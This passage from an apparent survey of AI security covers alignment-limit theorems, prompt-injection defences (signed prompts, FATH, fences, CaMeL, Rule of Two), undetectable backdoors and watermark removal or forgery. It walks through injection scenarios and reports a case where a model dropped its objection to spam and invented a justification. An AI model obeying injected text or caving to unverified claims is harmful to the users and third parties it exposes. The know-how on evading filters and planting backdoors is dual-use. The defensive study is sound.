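P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training may make α extremely small. But a language model continues text in keeping with what came before, so a prompt that resembles the bad component's writing increases that component's weight. Wolf and colleagues prove that, if α is above zero, some prompt of about this many sentences will make the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋:

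(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here β measures how much evidence each sentence gives that the text comes from P₋ rather than P₊, and ε is how close the model's average behaviour score must get to the bad component's. Scores run from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 5 and ε is 0.1. If α is one in a million, the formula gives about 3.5 sentences. Training that reduces α to one in a trillion raises this to only 6.3, because the length depends on the logarithm of α. Generating 100 answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence.

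The theorem's assumptions are strong. P₋ must behave badly on average after every possible prompt, and must remain distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. A model that sometimes produces a harmful sentence but usually corrects it in the next may have no component that satisfies these assumptions.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract a real bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used its writing to prompt the original. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after a few sentences, roughly as predicted. However, they tested disagreeable behaviour and anti-immigration views, which are much easier to produce than working instructions for a weapon.

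Wolf and colleagues also found signs that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer (a smaller α) but easier to distinguish (a larger β). The first change lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, but the second shortens it, so some of the benefit of training may be lost. They leave this as a conjecture.

The theorem doesn't show that an outsider can find the prompt easily, or that the prompt would get past an input filter. Limiting prompt length would help in theory, but a limit of a few sentences would make most models useless for ordinary work.

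Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, try to combine this argument with the one about weak filters. They report that extra filtering reduces the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levels off above zero. This is weak evidence of a permanent floor, because they identified harm by keywords and tested only a limited range of filters.

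### Escaping the assumptions

The theorem about input filters mainly assumes that the filter has less compute than the model. An operator could remove that assumption by giving the filter as much compute as the model, but this would require a lot of compute. A cascade wouldn't reduce the amount needed against the attacks in the proof, because its lightweight first stage couldn't identify which prompts needed further checking. Ball and colleagues add that an equally capable filter would need safety checks of its own, and that an operator who trusted it could use it in place of the original model.

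Extra compute also doesn't help a filter if the model cooperates with the attacker. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues prove that when the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter with a realistic running time can detect the harmful prompts, even if the filter is slower than the model. An operator could face this situation after buying a model with a backdoor.

Another reply is to drop the assumption that the filter can't look inside the model, and read the model's internal states, for example with activation probes. A model that solves a puzzle has to represent the hidden request somewhere in its calculations, where a probe might find it. Ball and colleagues themselves conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. But access doesn't guarantee detection. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that defending against backdoors is impossible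 for classes of functions rich enough that their workings can be hidden.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection if they represent instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. This supports David C's doubts about a complete fix. Changing the architecture to enforce that separation might help, but the proof does not establish whether the resulting model could be secure.

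Developers can also try to prove something about one particular filter instead of seeking a general guarantee. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) does this for three toxic-text classifiers, using mathematically defined regions that each classifier should block. Every test with box-shaped regions found part of the region that the classifier failed to block. The method can give definite answers where the general theorems can't, though the answers so far have been discouraging.

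If the model's outputs are restricted, the assumption that it can produce any text no longer holds. If a company approves every possible answer in advance, a filter only has to check that the answer is on the list. Glukhov and colleagues note that this makes the model much less useful, and that permitted answers may still combine into something harmful.

For agents, the filter can check actions instead of text. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. Software can enforce a daily payment limit exactly, because it only has to add up the amounts. It can't guarantee that a confirmation will eventually follow every payment, because it has to release the payment before it knows whether the confirmation will come. A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved addresses is harder still to enforce. Software can check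 the address exactly, but it needs a classifier to recognise personal information, and the classifier will make mistakes.

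## Cryptographic protection

Cryptography can show who issued a message or file and whether anyone has altered it since, and it can keep outsiders from reading it. It can't show that the content is true or harmless. If a manager signs an instruction to delete a company's backups, the signature proves only that the instruction is genuine.

Within those limits, cryptographic protection is much harder to defeat than a filter. An attacker can reword a request until a classifier misses it, but needs the secret key to produce a valid signature.

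### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash has 256 bits, and changing one letter of the file changes about half of them. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file. However, an attacker who can replace both the file and its published hash will pass this check. A digital signature closes the gap with a pair of keys, which are large numbers. The issuer calculates the signature from the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In RSA, a classic scheme, the calculation for a hash h is:

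signature = h^d mod n

valid if signature^e mod n = h

The numbers n and e form the public key, and d is secret. Suppose n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. A file with the hash 5 gets the signature 5^7 mod 33 = 14, and a reader who calculates 14^3 mod 33 gets 5 again. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 6, the check fails. Anyone who finds the prime factors of n can work out d, so real keys use an n with hundreds of digits.

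When the sender and the checker can share a secret key, they can use a message authentication code, a faster method that mixes the key into the hash. But anyone who can check such a code can also forge one.

### Protecting models and data

A developer can sign a model's weights before publishing them, and a company that downloads the model can check the signature before running it. This catches a copy that someone has altered since, for example on a hacked download site. Publishers can sign datasets too. If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, the publisher can add a hash of each page, so that developers notice when a domain's new owner has replaced the content. But web pages also change for innocent reasons, so developers have to throw away many harmless pages.

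Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Secure hardware narrows this gap by keeping the model encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected area of the processor that the machine's owner can't read. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed hash of the software it has loaded. The developer can withhold the decryption key until it receives an attestation for the right software. However, researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, often with physical access to the machine.

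Encrypted computation lets a server work on data that it never decrypts. Suppose a hospital wants a server to add 7 and 5 without learning either number. The hospital adds a secret number to each, 40 to the first and 23 to the second, and sends 47 and 28. The server returns their sum, 75, and the hospital subtracts 63, the sum of its secret numbers, to get 12. A language model also needs multiplication and more complicated functions, and the known methods for those add so much computation that they remain impractical for large chatbots.

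| Method | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights and datasets | Altering a file after its publisher has signed it | Faults present before signing, and theft of the signing key |
| Encrypted storage and transfer | Reading a stolen disk or an intercepted download | Theft from a machine that is running the model |
| Secure hardware | Spying by the machine's owner or by other programs | Flaws in the chip, and learning parts of the model through queries |
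| Encrypted computation | Spying by the server on the user's data | Harmful requests, which the server can't read either |

None of these methods prevents prompt injection. Peh (2025) notes in *Prompt Fencing* that secrecy doesn't help when the attack depends on how the model interprets the text.

### Backdoors that were there before signing

A valid signature shows that a particular company released a model, but the company or one of its suppliers may have planted a backdoor first. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing may never find it. One of their constructions uses a digital signature as the trigger. Suppose a bank buys a program that decides on loan applications, and the supplier has added a hidden check:

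decision(x) = approve if x contains a valid signature, otherwise model(x)

Here x is the application, and the supplier hides the signature in small details of the data. Only the supplier can produce a valid signature. The bank would have to forge one to find any application on which the altered program differs from the original, so no realistic number of test applications will reveal the backdoor. Someone who sees one doctored application still can't make another.

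An engineer who reads the program might notice the added check. For some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore hide the backdoor in the random numbers that the supplier uses during training. The finished weights then look normal even to someone who also has the training data. This second proof needs a stronger cryptographic assumption, and it covers networks far simpler than language models.

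As a partial defence, the paper suggests that a buyer average the model's answers over slightly randomised copies of each input, much as SmoothLLM does with prompts, since random changes will usually break a signature hidden in the input. Signing the training data helps less, because poisoned examples that pass screening receive a valid signature too.

### Secret marks for genuine instructions

Several defences against prompt injection try to authenticate the user's instructions.

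*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) replaces sensitive commands with secret, meaningless code words. When the user asks an assistant to delete a file, software replaces "delete" with its code word before the request reaches the model. The model turns the code word into a real deletion command and any ordinary "delete" into an invalid one. A separate program carries out only the real command. An email that says "delete everything" should therefore have no effect, because its author doesn't know the code word.

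In Suo's tests, no unsigned command led to a deletion. A version built on GPT-4 also carried out every signed command, while one built on the much smaller ChatGLM-6B got only 73% of the signed multilingual commands right. The tests covered a single command, and the attackers didn't try to discover the code word. Despite the name, the code word is a password, so anyone who learns it can use it in any message, whereas a digital signature is valid only for the message its owner signed.

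*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids reusing a secret. The application uses a message authentication code to generate five new tags for every request. Two mark the user's instruction and the outside text. The model uses the other three to label its reasoning, its answer to the user and its answer to anything else. A simple program then returns only the text tagged as the answer to the user. Most defences of this kind tell the model to ignore injected instructions, but FATH lets the model answer them as long as it puts the answer in the section that the program discards.

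Wang and colleagues then let the attacker know everything about the defence except the tags. On GPT-3.5, the attacks never succeeded, compared with 61% to 84% of the time without a defence. On Llama 3 8B, they succeeded 26% to 34% of the time, compared with 60% to 98% without a defence. Answers to ordinary requests got worse on both models. On a ten-point scale, Llama 3's average score fell from 8.31 to 6.73, perhaps because the program also discards the model's reasoning.

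### Why the check has to run outside the model

The attacks on Llama 3 succeeded without the attacker guessing a tag. The injected text contained an instruction to put the attacker's answer in the section for the user, and the model sometimes did so, using the right tag. The program outside could check that the tag was genuine, but not that the model had sorted the answers correctly. In a further test on GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded 6% to 18% of the time without the secret tags, and 34% to 56% of the time without the instructions on how to sort the answers. Most of the protection therefore came from the model following its instructions, which injections try to prevent.

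A model also can't reliably check signatures, because it would have to do exact arithmetic on very large numbers, and the attacker's text could cause it to treat the check as successful. *A2AS* (2025) avoids both problems by putting an ordinary program in front of the model, where it can reject any prompt whose hash doesn't match.

Peh's system also checks signatures before the model reads the prompt. The application wraps each part of the prompt in a "fence" labelled with where the text came from and whether to trust it, then signs the text and the label together. If an attacker writes a fake fence that marks their own text as trusted, the signature is invalid and a gateway rejects the prompt. In Peh's tests, injections succeeded in 260 of 300 cases without the fences and in none with them. Signing and checking together took about 0.22 seconds.

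The signature guarantees that the label is genuine, but the model can still ignore the label. Current models aren't trained to read these fences, so Peh explained them in the prompt, much as spotlighting does with its marks. The test was also static and didn't include documents that an application retrieves by itself. Nasr and colleagues' results against spotlighting give good reason to expect that an adaptive attacker would succeed more often.

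To avoid depending on the model's obedience, software can check again after the model has proposed an action. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) describe this approach in *Protecting Context and Prompts*. An agent often breaks a request into smaller instructions. In their system, it signs each of these and attaches the signature of the instruction it came from, so a program can trace every step back to the user's original request. Before any tool runs, the program works out what the new instruction may do:

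allowed(new) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

The symbol ∩ means that all three must permit the action. Suppose the user lets an agent read sales figures, and a database tool can also read passwords. If an injected sentence in a report causes the agent to try to look up passwords, the program blocks the lookup because the original request didn't allow it. Permissions can shrink from one step to the next, but an injection can never expand them.

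Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system detected every attack in tests covering six attack categories and raised no false alarms. They chose the attacks themselves, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform runs the system, so independent adaptive tests would be more convincing. The proof about permissions doesn't depend on those tests, but it assumes the user's original permissions were sensible, and it doesn't rule out an injection that misuses an action those permissions allow.

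A genuine sender can also pass on hostile text without knowing it. Suppose a manager forwards a supplier's email to an agent and writes "please deal with this". The email contains a hidden instruction to pay future invoices into a different account. The manager's signature is valid for the whole message, including the hidden instruction. Signing the manager's sentence separately from the quoted email would help, because software could then treat only that sentence as an instruction. But the agent still has to read the email to deal with it, so the supplier's text can influence what the agent does.

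The same problem affects an agent's memory. Rajagopalan and Rao protect it with a chain of hashes, in which each new hash covers the previous one, the signed request and the result:

H(new) = SHA-256(H(old), signature, result)

If anyone later changes an entry in the hash chain, the hashes no longer match, but the chain also preserves any injection in a web page that a tool returned.

### Claims of permission that nobody checks

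Most chatbots can't verify what users say about themselves, and attackers exploit this. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's Talos security researchers, draws on prompt logs that attackers' AI tools had left on computers. Attackers could often trick the models just by claiming to have permission or to own the equipment in question, and the researchers found no sophisticated techniques.

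In one case, a model objected to a bulk-mail campaign because the recipients had never signed up for it. The operator replied that they were former users of a website the operator ran. The model withdrew its objection and invented an explanation for the evidence that contradicted this claim.

Software could check some of these claims. If a user claims to own a server, the model's operator could choose a code, and the user could prove control of the server by placing the code on it or by signing the code with the server's secret key. The model would then receive the result of the check and wouldn't have to rely on how believable the user sounded.

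However, the proof has to cover the right fact. The bulk-mail operator seems to have owned the website, according to Talos, and would probably have passed an ownership test. The important question was whether the recipients had agreed to receive the emails, and only records from the recipients could have settled that. Verification also doesn't help when an attacker splits a job into parts that need no special permission or switches to a model without safeguards, both of which Talos saw.

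The logs don't show how often unsupported claims succeed. Talos says most of the attackers it studied got models to comply, but it doesn't count refusals, and attackers who gave up after an early refusal would have left fewer traces. Even so, some models accepted an unverified claim as proof.

### Signed records for pictures and video

Cryptography can also help people find out where a model's output came from. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching signed records to pictures, video and other files. Rajagopalan and Rao note that Google, OpenAI and Adobe have adopted it. The record can show which camera or AI system made a file and how people edited it later. It also contains a hash of the content, which no longer matches if someone changes the content. Changing the record itself makes the signature invalid.

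Removing the whole record is much easier than forging one. A screenshot doesn't include it, and some websites delete it when users upload a file. A missing record proves very little, because most files never had one. A valid record can also mislead. If someone uses a C2PA camera to photograph a synthetic image on a high-quality screen, the camera will accurately record that it took the photograph. Provenance records also don't help viewers who don't notice the label.

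A watermark is part of the content, so it may survive a screenshot or copy-and-paste that would remove a signed record. But a watermark gives statistical evidence, which can be wrong.

### Counting words from a secret list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the best-known text watermarks in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to put half of the vocabulary on a list. It then multiplies the odds of the listed tokens, typically by about 7. If two words are equally likely and only one is on the list, the chance of picking the listed one rises from 50% to 88%. If the model is 99.9% sure of a word that isn't on the list, the chance of picking anything else stays below 1%. The watermark is therefore weak in text that leaves little choice of words, such as code or short factual answers.

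The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the list for each position and counts how many tokens were on it. For N tokens, of which k were on the list, it calculates:

z = (k − N/2) / √(N/4)

In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 will be on the list by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the detector finds 130, z is about 4.2, a score that fewer than 2 in 100,000 ordinary texts would reach. If someone paraphrases the text and only 108 listed tokens remain, z falls to about 1.1. Roughly one ordinary text in seven would score at least that high, so the result is inconclusive.

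The paraphrase has weakened the watermark without removing it. In the example, 54% of the tokens are still on the list, and the same share in a text of 2,500 tokens would give a z of 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues later found that they could still detect watermarks after people had paraphrased the text, but needed about 800 tokens on average.

Like input filters, detectors make mistakes at scale. With a threshold of 4, a detector would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human texts, or around 300 if a service checked 10 million. That error rate may be acceptable for statistics about AI use, but not when a flag is the only evidence that a student cheated.

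### SynthID and pseudorandom codes

Changing token probabilities to add a watermark can make the text slightly worse. SynthID, Google's family of watermarks, avoids most of this loss in text. At each step, the software draws several candidate tokens using the model's normal probabilities and holds a knockout tournament between them. In each round, the secret key assigns every candidate a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and ties are broken at random. With two different candidates and one round, the winner has a 1 three quarters of the time, while a token in ordinary text has a 1 half the time. The detector checks for this surplus of 1s. If one token has a probability close to 1, the candidates will almost always be identical, and the tournament then adds no detectable signal.

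Each token keeps its normal probability when averaged over all possible keys. Google tested the watermark on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant drop in users' ratings. For pictures, SynthID instead uses one neural network to add a faint pattern to the finished image and another to detect it. By 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

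Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, give a stronger guarantee. A model needs random bits to pick its tokens, and their method replaces these with bits that look random but satisfy many secret rules. In a simplified version, each rule says that three particular bits contain an even number of 1s. Truly random bits satisfy about half of the rules, while the watermarked bits satisfy all of them. If later edits flip each bit with probability p, each rule still holds with probability:

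(1 + (1 − 2p)³) / 2

If edits flip a fifth of the bits, about 608 of 1,000 rules still hold, whereas random bits would satisfy about 500, with a typical deviation of 16. Someone without the key doesn't know which bits each rule covers. Under plausible but unproved assumptions, no efficient program without the key can distinguish watermarked output from normal output, however many samples it examines, so the watermark can't noticeably reduce quality.

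### Removing and forging watermarks

A watermark that nobody can notice is still one that somebody may be able to remove. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without much loss of quality. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the method. The proof imagines someone who makes a long series of small random changes to a text and keeps only those that leave it as good as before. After enough changes, the result is close to a random choice among all good answers to the prompt, and depends hardly at all on the text the attacker started with. Then:

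chance of detection ≤ f + ε

Here f is the detector's false alarm rate on text unrelated to the key, and ε measures how much the result still depends on the original. A useful detector must have a low f, so it will nearly always miss the final text.

The proof assumes that the attacker can judge quality reliably, that a reasonable share of small changes preserve it, and that such changes can lead from any good answer to most others in a practical number of steps. Nobody can prove the last assumption for real language. It is more plausible for an essay about a summer holiday, which can take many forms, than for a precise legal clause, which may have only a few acceptable versions. The attacker's judgement is also imperfect, so small losses of quality or changes of meaning may accumulate.

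Zhang and colleagues reply that judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, and that better models will make the assumptions more realistic. In experiments, they also removed three published text watermarks with only minor loss of quality. This is good evidence against relying on watermarks to catch a determined forger. But removal takes many steps, so a student copying an answer five minutes before a deadline is unlikely to bother. Someone willing to make the effort could also use an open-weight model that adds no watermark.

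Forgery is a separate problem. Suppose someone inserts the word "not" into a watermarked report that says a medicine is safe for children. Nearly all the tokens are unchanged, so the detector will still attribute the report to the company's model. Any watermark that survives small edits has this weakness, whereas the same edit would invalidate a digital signature. An attacker can also add an AI watermark to a genuine photograph to make people doubt it. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev report that they could forge or remove leading text watermarks more than 80% of the time on average, for under $50.

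Developers also have to decide who may use the watermark detector. If it is public, attackers can keep editing a text until the detector no longer finds the watermark, but if it is private, most people who receive a suspicious text can't check it. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the public key lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. Signed records are easy to remove and watermarks are easier to forge than signatures, so a publisher has good reason to use both.

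### When secrecy hides misuse

Encryption hides data from everyone without the key, including people looking for attacks. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which concerns AI agents on supercomputers, describes an agent with valid credentials that follows an injected instruction to steal data. The agent sends the data out through the encrypted connection it normally uses to reach its language model. Every login is genuine, and traditional monitoring tools have difficulty interpreting the traffic.

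Model providers face a similar problem with customers who want zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that the provider discards these customers' prompts and responses after analysing them. It can check each request but can't connect requests from different days. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, gives the example of an operation against about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, so individual requests could look harmless. Anthropic began storing data for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5, but many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept.

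Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposed a compromise in September 2026, and a public beta followed in November. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberweapons, and send alerts to the customer. According to Pogorelec, the alerts contain no prompts or responses, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month before the announcement, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

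The monitoring software has to read conversations in decrypted form, so the customer's keys don't hide them from it. Customers still have to trust the provider to run that software as promised. Help Net Security points out that they also have to investigate the alerts themselves. A large bank probably has the staff for this, but a smaller company may not. If the customer itself is misusing the model, the alert goes to the organisation responsible, so the system is better suited to stolen accounts and misbehaving agents than to dishonest customers. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false alarm rates, so outsiders can't yet judge how much protection customers get in return for the extra work.

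### When the algorithms fail

Rajagopalan and Rao argue that an attacker would have to break the underlying cryptography to get past their system. AI has recently made this argument less reassuring. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, correcting the software can't remove them, and users have to switch to different algorithms.

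The companies didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses would let anyone forge a signature. They described no immediate threat to the public. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. The US government has urged organisations to adopt these standards as soon as possible, and eight large companies supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

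A broken signature algorithm would also cast doubt on old records. A forger could create a provenance record today and date it 2024, and checking the signature would not reveal the forgery. Publishers can reduce this risk by having a trusted service add timestamps signed with a sound algorithm to existing records before the old algorithm fails. Encrypted messages are harder to protect because an eavesdropper may already have stored them and can decrypt them later.

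New algorithms can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and anyone can confirm it by checking that the code recovers keys and signs messages they choose. Developers can protect themselves by signing each file with both an old and a new algorithm and accepting it only if both signatures are valid, so that a forger would have to break both algorithms.

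The new signatures can also make authenticated prompts much longer. Peh's system uses a conventional algorithm, EdDSA, and leaves each signature in the text that the model reads. A common EdDSA signature takes up 88 characters. With the shortest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, the signature for each signed part of the prompt would take up 3,228 characters, and the model would have to process them all. An operator could avoid this by having the gateway remove the signatures after checking them, since the model can't verify them.

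## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Even with training, filters and signatures, a model may still follow an injected instruction. Developers can therefore assume that some injections will succeed and limit the harm they can do. For example, an assistant that can't send messages can't forward private files to a stranger, even if an attacker tricks it into trying by email.

### The confused deputy

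David C's comparison with SQL injection shows that a language model's prompt has no separate place for text that will be treated only as data. A parameterised query, the usual remedy for SQL injection, gives a database such a place. If a website looks up customers by name, the programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it, then the visitor's text to fill the gap. If the visitor types a deletion command, the database searches for a customer with that name instead of running the command.

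David C therefore prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged user tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". A developer should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. If the business can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

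He also recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between two software developers. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who writes to a company can't read its files, so a model that has just opened the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

Industry guidance has moved the same way. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a new top ten for language-model applications. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* reports that prompt injection stayed first and that "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the project's leaders open the guide by advising developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to design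 the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

The OWASP ranking mostly reflects expert opinion. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* reports that a vote among practitioners counted for about 75% and data on 7,714 incidents for 25%. Prompt injection came first even though relatively few recorded incidents involved it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Excessive agency has stronger support because the votes and the incident data agreed on it.

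Research has been slower to change. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds concerned deceptive inputs such as injections and jailbreaks. Only four dealt mainly with agents' actions, such as misusing a tool or escaping from a restricted environment.

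### Least privilege and sandboxes

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* applies this principle to every tool a model can call and distinguishes narrow tools from open-ended ones. Suppose a shop's assistant tells customers when their parcels will arrive. If its tool can run any database query, one injection could expose every customer's address. A tool that can only return the delivery date for the current customer's order limits an injection to looking up that date.

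Like the signature check, the permission check has to happen outside the model. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that the system receiving requests, such as the shop's database, decide whether to allow each one. If the assistant logs in with the customer's own permissions, the database will reject a request for someone else's order, whatever led the model to make it. OpenAI's guidance for businesses adds that such controls must also work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned, so they are useful even when nobody is attacking.

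A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes two versions. OpenClaw, an agent program, can run each session's tools in a separate container, but users have to turn this on and, according to its documentation, the boundary is imperfect. Another program, nono, uses the core of the operating system to restrict the agent to a list of permitted resources from the moment it starts. The model can't override nono, which also keeps passwords and similar credentials out of the agent's memory.

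A sandbox doesn't control how an agent uses what is inside it. A coding agent has to be able to edit the project it works on, so an injection could still make it add a security flaw to the code. Network restrictions have a similar weakness if they let the agent contact a website where anyone can post, because an attacker could have it post stolen data there and then collect it.

Restrictions can also reveal an attack in progress. David C points out that attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an injection, and the early ones may cause failed tool calls. An operator who logs and investigates these failures may catch the attacker before an attempt succeeds.

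### The Rule of Two

Least privilege doesn't tell a developer which permissions are dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

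An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, which usually means that a person approves its actions.

Suppose an assistant reads incoming email, can see the user's private files and can send messages. A spam email instructs it to collect the private files and send them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant can read the spam, open the files and send the message. The developer can prevent it by restricting any one of these abilities, but each choice leaves some risks.

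| Property restricted | How the assistant changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads email only from trusted senders | A trusted sender may forward hostile text or lose control of their account |
| B | It can't see the inbox or private files | It may send spam or misleading messages, and it loses much of its usefulness |
| C | It sends messages only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves the draft | It may give the user a false summary, or the user may approve a draft without reading it |

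For most email assistants, C is probably the best property to restrict, because people want help with mail from strangers and the assistant needs the files to write good replies.

An agent can sometimes change configuration during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be permanent because any injection from the web stays in the model's context. A new session removes the injection, unless the agent carries over notes that contain it.

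The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but it's crude because it treats a private lunch invitation the same as a private medical record. Meta also acknowledges that the rule suits some useful agents poorly, such as those that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

### Separating the planner from the reader

A more precise approach controls how each piece of data can affect an agent's actions. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides an agent's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and selects which tools to use, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. If an email contains an instruction to delete files, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything.

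CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, turns this pattern into a working system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that the privileged model writes its plan as a short computer program before the agent reads any outside data. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the budget notes to go to Priya. The plan might be:

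1. notes = find_file("budget notes")
2. summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", notes)
3. send_email(to = "Priya", body = summary)

A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. The names "notes" and "summary" stand for contents that the privileged model never sees. If the notes contain an instruction to email the attacker as well, the quarantined model may include it in the summary, but the attacker can't add a fourth step to the plan, which still has only one email in it.

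Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Outside data can't create a new branch in the plan, though it may determine which branch the interpreter takes if the planner wrote an "if" into the program.

### Labels and policies

A fixed plan doesn't protect the values inside it. Suppose the user instead asks the agent to send the summary to the project lead listed in the notes. The plan now has to take the address from the notes, and anyone who can edit the notes can replace it with their own. The agent then carries out the plan exactly and sends the summary to the attacker.

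CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. When the interpreter calculates a new value, the result keeps the restrictions of everything that went into it. For example, if a summary combines two files:

readers(summary) = readers(file 1) ∩ readers(file 2)

If Priya, Tom and Lena may read the first file but only Priya and Tom may read the second, only Priya and Tom may read the summary. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might require every recipient of an email to be a permitted reader of its contents. The interpreter would allow an email containing the summary to go to Priya but block one to Lena or the attacker's address. The check uses the labels and not the wording, so rephrasing the injection doesn't help.

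The protection is only as good as the policy. If a company lets all its employees read all its files, an injection can still send the salary list to the wrong colleague, or to an attacker who controls a colleague's account. A very strict policy would block much ordinary work or require the user to approve it, and users who get many approval requests may stop reading them. Somebody also has to write policies for every tool and keep the labels accurate as staff join and leave.

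### CaMeL on AgentDojo

CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Peters-Gill and colleagues then tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, in which a coordinating agent divides the user's request among specialists in areas such as email and calendars. They ran 949 injection cases on each of five models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

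| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The team configured no policies, so these results come from fixed plans alone. The test was also static, and GPT-5.5 resisted its attacks without the added defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since adaptive attackers in a large competition found successful injections against every leading model tested.

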